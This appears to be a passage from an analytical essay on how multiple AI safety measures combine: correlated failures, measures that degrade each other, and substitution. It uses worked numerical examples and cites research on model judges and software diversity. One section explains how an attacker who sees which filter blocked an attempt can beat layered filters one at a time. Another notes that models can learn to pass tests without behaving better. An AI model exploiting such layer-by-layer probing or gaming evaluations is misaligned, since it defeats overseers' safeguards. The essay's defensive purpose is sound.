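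Testing measures separately also hides the difference. Yang mentions an earlier comparison in which three language-model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same collection. The scores show that the judges are about equally accurate, but two of them could both be wrong on none of the cases or on nearly 15% of them. Even a complete record of the mistakes each judge made alone could not show how either would perform after engineers combined them in one system.

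Finally, the Swiss cheese picture makes correlated failure easy to see. Its slices have fixed holes, so people ask whether the holes line up. Dung and Mai's version has three panels that differ only in how strongly the failures are correlated. The picture can't show anti-complementarity, because the holes in one slice would have to grow when another slice was added. It can show substitution, as the part of a slice that lies behind solid cheese, but this is easy to miss because viewers are looking at the holes.

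A commenter on the essay, niplav, also questioned the picture because it has few dimensions, while real plans can vary in a great many ways. The number of dimensions does not change the formula for the joint miss rate, but extra dimensions may give an attacker many more routes to try.

### An attacker who chooses the cases

In the usual Swiss cheese model, a hazard travels in a straight line and gets through only where the holes line up. In OscarD's version, an attacker changes direction to get through holes that do not line up. This is a serious objection to relying on measured correlation, because layers that fail independently on ordinary cases may all fail on a case designed to beat them.

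Suppose the ten techniques are filters, each of which a randomly chosen trick beats one time in ten. An attacker who has to beat all ten at once by luck needs ten billion attempts on average. But an attacker who can see which filter blocked an attempt, and can combine tricks without spoiling them, can beat the filters one at a time, with about ten attempts each, or 100 in all. No filter has become less effective, so this is correlated failure, caused by the attacker's choice of cases.

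Measuring correlation is still useful. An attacker can immediately exploit ordinary cases that the layers all miss, so a high correlation is bad news, although a low one is only weakly reassuring. OscarD notes that layers can also delay an attacker and alert the defenders, and someone who makes 100 attempts is easier to notice than someone who makes ten. The objection is also weaker where there is no attacker. Shah and colleagues treat the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI system as the adversary in misalignment, but neither is an adversary when a system causes harm by mistake.

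Another commenter, Chris Leong, compared weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank, which is a different problem. No child would stop any tank, so each has a miss rate of 100%, and multiplying these rates correctly gives a joint miss rate of 100%. The mistake would be to use miss rates measured against a weaker threat.

### Strong barriers and many barriers

A commenter called zeshen objected that safety engineers do not choose between one strong barrier and many weak ones. They add barriers because even a very good one can fail, so zeshen considers additional barriers straightforwardly good. OscarD replied that limited resources force a choice between a few stronger layers and more layers with less spent on each.

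Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different decisions. If a strong barrier is already in place and adding a second doesn't change the first one's miss rate, the pair can't be worse than the strong barrier alone, however correlated their failures are. Whether to add the second then depends only on its cost. When a fixed budget must buy either two layers or one stronger layer, correlation can determine which is better. Two independent layers that each miss 10% together miss 1%, the same as a single layer with a 1% miss rate. If their misses have a correlation of 0.43, as those of Yang's paired judges did, they together miss 4.9%, about five times as much as the single layer.

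### When only the total counts

The labels largely do not matter for deciding whether to release a system today, because the decision depends on how much harm gets through. If the measures let 60 dangerous cases through and the limit is 20, the developer should not release the system, whatever the reason for the failures.

But the total does not tell the developer what to change. Suppose 60 of 1,000 cases get past A and B, either because their misses overlap or because B rewrites the text that A checks. The same repair has very different results:

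| Change | Cases that get through if the misses overlap | Cases that get through if B damages A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Let A read the original text | 60 | 10 |
| Make B's misses independent of A's | 10 | 60 |
| Remove B | 100 | 100 |

A developer who knows only the total cannot tell which of the two repairs is needed, and the wrong one would waste time and money while 60 cases still got through. If the pair already lets only 10 through, B adds little because of substitution, and no repair is needed.

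## What each diagnosis means for a safety portfolio

Suppose a company's only safety measure, A, misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous cases, and the company can afford one change. Whether it should add a second measure, repair A or spend the money elsewhere depends on how the two measures would combine.

### When the new measure damages the old one

The company adds B, which misses 20% of cases, but adding B raises A's miss rate from 10% to 70%. If their misses are independent, A and B together miss 140 of every 1,000 cases, 40 more than A missed alone.

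| Arrangement | Cases that get through |
|---|---|
| A alone | 100 |
| B alone | 200 |
| A and B as they are | 140 |
| A and B, with A's miss rate reduced to 30% | 60 |
| A and B, with A's miss rate back at 10% | 20 |

Removing B would prevent 40 harms immediately. A full repair would prevent 120. Even a partial repair could be worthwhile, because the pair does better than A alone once A misses fewer than half of all cases.

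Adding a third layer while keeping B is a poor response. A new measure that independently misses half of all cases would cut the number that get through from 140 to 70, but if the company also removed B, only 50 would get through.

The easiest fix may be to change the order in which developers apply the measures. Duddu and colleagues extended DEF\Con, their procedure for predicting conflicts, to search for a conflict-free order when several defences belong to the same stage of development. Under its rules, a step that changes the whole model must come first in its stage, so reordering cannot resolve a conflict between two such steps.

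Developers can also redesign protections that conflict. For example, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered images, can conflict with a watermark that identifies the model's owner. Duddu and colleagues cite a watermark that avoids this by using images with larger alterations than the training covers. Another option is to train for two protections at once instead of one after the other. This often weakens the protections or makes the model less accurate, and researchers have struggled to extend it beyond two defences.

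Separation is useful when one measure could corrupt a signal that another depends on. Because training can teach a model to pass a test without behaving better, a developer can train on some tests and reserve others for release decisions. The drawback is that training cannot correct problems that only the reserved tests reveal. Separation fails if the same tricks let a model pass both sets of tests, so the two sets should differ in more than wording.

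### When both measures miss the same cases

Now suppose that B doesn't affect A and misses only 50 cases, all of which A also misses. Another candidate, C, misses 300 cases, independently of A. B alone misses a sixth as many cases as C, but A and B together miss 50, while A and C together miss only 30.

If neither candidate affects A, the company can compare them by running both on the 100 cases that A misses. B stops 50 of these and C stops 70. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general rule that a second layer's contribution is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second layer stops. They also found that the diversity of a set of safeguards depends on the attacker and the model, so the company should repeat the comparison when either changes.

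The company should also consider replacing A, which adds nothing to B because it misses everything that B misses. If C's misses are independent of B's as well, B and C together let only 15 cases through. The company would overlook this pair if it looked only for a measure to add to A.

The alternative is to remove the common cause. If the 50 shared misses come from gaps in a log that both measures read, B could be given a separate log with as many gaps that occur independently of those in the first. Only about 5 cases would then get past both measures.

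A new version of a safety measure may be too similar to the original to catch the failures it misses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports on two language-model judges that shared a base model and training procedure and differed only in random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same collection. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number of independent votes by only 0.11. Choosing judges from different model families did not reliably make their errors more diverse either.

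### Choosing different methods

A developer with more layers to build than methods available has to decide how often to use each method. In their 2001 review of software diversity, Littlewood and colleagues describe a proof by Littlewood and Miller that, other things being equal, it is best to use every method and spread them as evenly as possible. With five layers and methods A, B and C, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC.

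The earlier example of plain and coded requests, in equal numbers, shows why. Filters built by method P miss 2% of the plain requests and 18% of the coded ones, and filters built by method Q do the reverse. If separate teams build four filters, and their misses are independent within each type of request, the results are:

| Four filters | Requests that get past all four, per million |
|---|---|
| Four P | 525 |
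| Three P and one Q | 59 |
| Two P and two Q | 13 |

The rule applies to layers but can fail when three versions decide by majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues report that three versions built by a mix of equally good methods can then do worse than three built separately by one method, which can in turn do worse than three identical copies.

Removing members from a voting panel can even help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, removing one group of judges with correlated errors corrected the majority verdict on 150 of 319 questions that the panel had got wrong. However, the researchers did not count how many correct verdicts the removal would have made wrong. Removing a layer, by contrast, can reduce misses only if that layer was making another less effective.

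"Other things being equal" matters because a partner can be very different and still too weak to help. Suppose method R misses 60% of plain requests and 15% of coded ones. R is slightly better than P on coded requests, which are the ones P misses more often. Together, P and R miss 19.5 requests in 1,000, about half of what independence would predict. But two filters built separately by method P miss 16.4, so a second P filter is the better choice.

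Two weaker methods can also beat two stronger ones if they differ enough in which requests they miss. P and Q each miss 10% of requests and together miss 3.6 in 1,000. Suppose two other methods each miss 13%. One misses 1% of plain requests and 25% of coded ones, and the other does the reverse. Together they miss 2.5 in 1,000. A developer choosing a pair therefore needs to consider both how often each method misses and how much their misses differ.

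A similar trade-off appears when developers combine answers from several language models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model beat mixing different models on many benchmarks, particularly when the models varied in quality. The result is only a parallel, because these were not safety tests and combining answers is different from letting any one layer stop a harm.

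### Combining ways of finding faults

The same mathematics applies to methods of finding faults in a single program. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from an experiment on railway signalling. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. They trained some students to read the code for faults and others to test how the program behaved, and used the results from 27 readers and 36 testers.

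The two groups found different faults hard. In the second program, 15% of checkers missed one fault that 94% of testers missed, while 81% of checkers missed another that only 28% of testers missed. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that would remain after two rounds of work:

| Program | Two rounds of checking | Two rounds of testing | One of each | One of each, assuming independence |
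|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

Using one round of each method was best for both programs, although testing was the weaker method. In the first program, this was true even though the two methods' weaknesses were slightly correlated. But the students did not work in pairs, so the table relies on the assumption that two people miss any particular fault independently.

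Negative correlation between two methods' weaknesses does not guarantee that mixing them is best, but in this experiment mixing was better even in the case that Littlewood and colleagues present as an exception. They sorted the faults into two classes and predicted the results for a program with equal numbers of each. They calculated that two rounds of testing would leave 19.2% of faults and one round of each method would leave 19.4%, despite the negative correlation. This calculation treats all faults in a class as equally hard to find, which makes repeating one method look better than it is. Using the published rates for individual faults raises the figure for two rounds of testing to about 23% and leaves the mixture at about 19%.

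The even-spread rule also holds here, but only if the planner is indifferent between the methods, whether using them once or repeatedly. If a day of testing is worth less than a day of checking, dividing the days equally doesn't meet this condition. Littlewood and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of each kind of work until the units are equally effective, which in their example would mean giving the testers more time.

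### When the new measure repeats old work

Finally, suppose B misses 10% of cases, independently of A, and doesn't affect A. Adding it would prevent 90 more harms. The company also faces 300 harms of another kind and has no protection against them. For the same money, it could buy a measure that stops half of these. If the harms are equally serious, the company should buy that measure and prevent 150 harms, even though B is much more effective on its own. If the harms that B prevents are twice as serious, the company should buy B, because preventing 90 of them is worth preventing 180 of the others.

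If a company with both A and B needs to cut spending, it should keep the cheaper one, since each misses 10% and dropping either would let 90 more cases through. If their miss rates differed, the company would have to weigh the saving against the extra harm.

Keeping both can still make sense while it is unclear which will work, but the company should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to stop funding one.

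### Mixed causes and repairs with side effects

More than one mechanism can be present. In the earlier four-condition test, anti-complementarity and correlated failure each added 20 cases to the 10 expected, for a total of 50. Fixing either one would leave 30 cases if the other stayed the same size, so the company should start with whichever fix is cheaper.

Fixing one problem can also create another. When Boeing developed its 777, it decided against using several different versions of the software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing reasoned that separate versions would require limiting communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Using several versions, a measure against correlated failure, would therefore have weakened another safety measure.

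Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, object that Boeing's argument suggests a choice between complete isolation and no diversity. They treat the amount of communication between teams as a trade-off. Correcting a mistake in a shared specification can improve every version, but explaining the correction may also lead the teams to think about the problem in the same way.

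A small calculation shows what matters. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of cases, and when one misses a case, the other misses it 40% of the time. Their joint miss rate is 10% × 40% = 4%. A correction to the shared instructions lowers each miss rate to 6% but makes the filters more alike:

| Chance that the other filter also misses, after the correction | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% |
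| 60% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 4.2% |

The correction helps unless the chance of a shared miss rises above two thirds. Salako and Strigini also point out that coordination can make versions less alike. A manager could let two teams choose their own algorithms as long as they choose different ones, which requires someone to know what both teams are doing.

### Different owners and shared budgets

The analysis so far assumes that one company controls both measures and bears all the harm. Suppose instead that a developer retrains its model to prevent 50 leaks of training data, and the retraining makes a customer's filter miss an additional 100 dangerous requests. If each leak and each missed request counts as one harm, total harm rises by 50, but the developer bears 50 fewer harms and has no reason to undo the change. The customer sees its filter getting worse and may not know why.

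The customer needs notice of such changes and a chance to repeat its tests before the new model replaces the old one. A contract could also make the developer pay for the extra misses, so the developer would have to weigh them against the leaks.

If 20 companies buy the same filter, they share its weaknesses, so an attack that gets past the filter at one company will probably work at all of them. A company that paid more for an equally accurate but different filter would make a simultaneous failure less likely, but most of the benefit would go to others.

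Substitution encourages each body to leave the work to someone else. Suppose two bodies could each install a measure costing $1 million, and preventing a harm is worth $10,000. The first measure would prevent 900 harms, worth $9 million, but the second would prevent only 90 more, worth $900,000, so only one is worth installing. Each body would prefer the other to pay for it, and if each assumes the other has done so, neither may install it.

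Measures with the same owner can compete for money. Suppose A is a team of reviewers and the company moves half of them to a new measure, B. A's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, and B independently misses 30%. Together they miss 120 of 1,000 cases, 20 more than A missed alone at full staff. This fits the definition of anti-complementarity because introducing B made A worse, but redesigning either measure would not help. Restoring A's staff while keeping B would reduce the missed cases to 30.

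A four-condition test would miss this problem if A had its full staff in every run. The company should instead compare giving A the whole budget with splitting it between A and B. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn those choosing diverse methods that equally good methods can differ in cost, and so leave different amounts for other work.

### Payoffs that depend on a threshold

A threshold can turn substitutes into complements. Suppose the company may release its product only if fewer than 20 of 1,000 dangerous cases get through. Measure A alone lets 100 through. Adding a second measure would cut this to 40, and adding a different one instead would cut it to 30, so neither addition alone is enough. Adding both would cut it to 12 if all three measures worked independently, which meets the threshold.

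The two extra measures are substitutes when judged by harms prevented, because they would prevent 60 and 70 harms separately but only 88 together. However, only adopting both would secure permission to release, so a buyer who evaluated them one at a time might reject both.

Thresholds also affect research. If each of two programmes needs $2 million to produce a usable result, splitting $2 million equally between them produces none. The even-spread rule does not apply here because it assumes each unit of work has some value on its own.

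### Variance and the probability of catastrophe

A diverse portfolio of safety research can reduce the probability of catastrophe, and critics of the comparison with investing are right that minimising this probability should be the goal. People who favour diversification sometimes make that comparison, and the critics object that investors diversify to reduce variance, often accepting a lower average return.

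For a single catastrophe with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), so the variance gives a planner no information beyond p. Suppose one plan is certain to leave a 10% risk, and another is equally likely to leave no risk or a 20% risk. Both leave a 10% chance of catastrophe overall, so a planner would gain nothing by paying extra for the more predictable plan.

If these are annual risks that stay the same for ten years, the less predictable plan is better, and an investor's dislike of variance would lead to the wrong choice. The predictable plan has a 35% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout (0.9¹⁰). The other has a 55% chance, because there is an even chance that its risk is zero every year.

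Diversification can still lower p when any one success is enough. Suppose a funder has $2 million and two approaches to choose from:

| Spending | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|
| $2 million on the first approach | 50% |
| $1 million on the first approach alone | 40% |
| $1 million on the second approach alone | 30% |
| $1 million on each, if they succeed independently | 58% |
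| $1 million on each, if the second works only when the first does | 40% |

In this example, catastrophe happens only if both approaches fail. Splitting the money between them, instead of spending it all on one, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 42% if the approaches are independent. If the second approach works only when the first does, splitting raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Splitting and funding only one are equally good when the correlation between the approaches is about 0.36.

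Correlation matters here because it affects the chance that every approach fails. The example also depends on diminishing returns, since the second $1 million adds only 10 percentage points to the first approach. With increasing returns, or a threshold that only the full $2 million can reach, concentrating the money on one approach may be better.

Variance does matter for smaller, repeated harms that are worse when they happen together, as in the earlier example of two measures that run on the same servers.

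### The order of checks

A company considering a new measure should usually ask three questions in this order:

1. Does the new measure make an existing one worse?
2. Does it miss the same cases as the existing measures?
3. Would the money prevent more harm elsewhere?

Interference is the first thing to check because it can make a new measure harmful, as when adding B raised the number of cases getting through from 100 to 140. Correlated failure and substitution can reduce a measure's contribution to zero but can't make it negative, apart from the measure's cost. Checking for interference first can also save work, because overlap measured in separate runs may change once one measure affects the other.

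This order is wrong when a quick calculation can rule the measure out. A leaves only 100 cases, so B can prevent at most 100 further harms. If B costs more than preventing all 100 is worth, the company can reject it without testing for interference.

The company can also investigate interference later if B misses fewer than 10% of cases with A in place, because the pair will then do better than A did alone, however badly B damages A. Correlation may then matter more, although the company still has to check whether B damages protections against other risks.

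Before the measures are built, designers should usually consider common causes of failure first. Giving two monitors separate logs is easy at the design stage but may be hard later. If every measure has to work, as with an alarm and the guards who respond to it, the second question leads to the wrong choice, because total harm is lower when the measures' failures overlap.

The table applies to layers against the same risk and leaves out their cost.

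| Diagnosis | Effect of adding the measure | Response | Characteristic mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-complementarity | Can be negative | Drop one measure, change the order, redesign or separate them, or restore lost funding | Adding a third layer while the damage continues |
| Correlated failure | Positive or zero | Choose a partner that stops what the first measure misses, or remove the common cause | Choosing the partner with the lowest miss rate of its own |
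| Substitution | Positive or zero, but smaller than the measure's effect alone | Fund an unprotected area, keep the cheaper measure, or hold both while it is unclear which works | Paying to repair a measure that already works |
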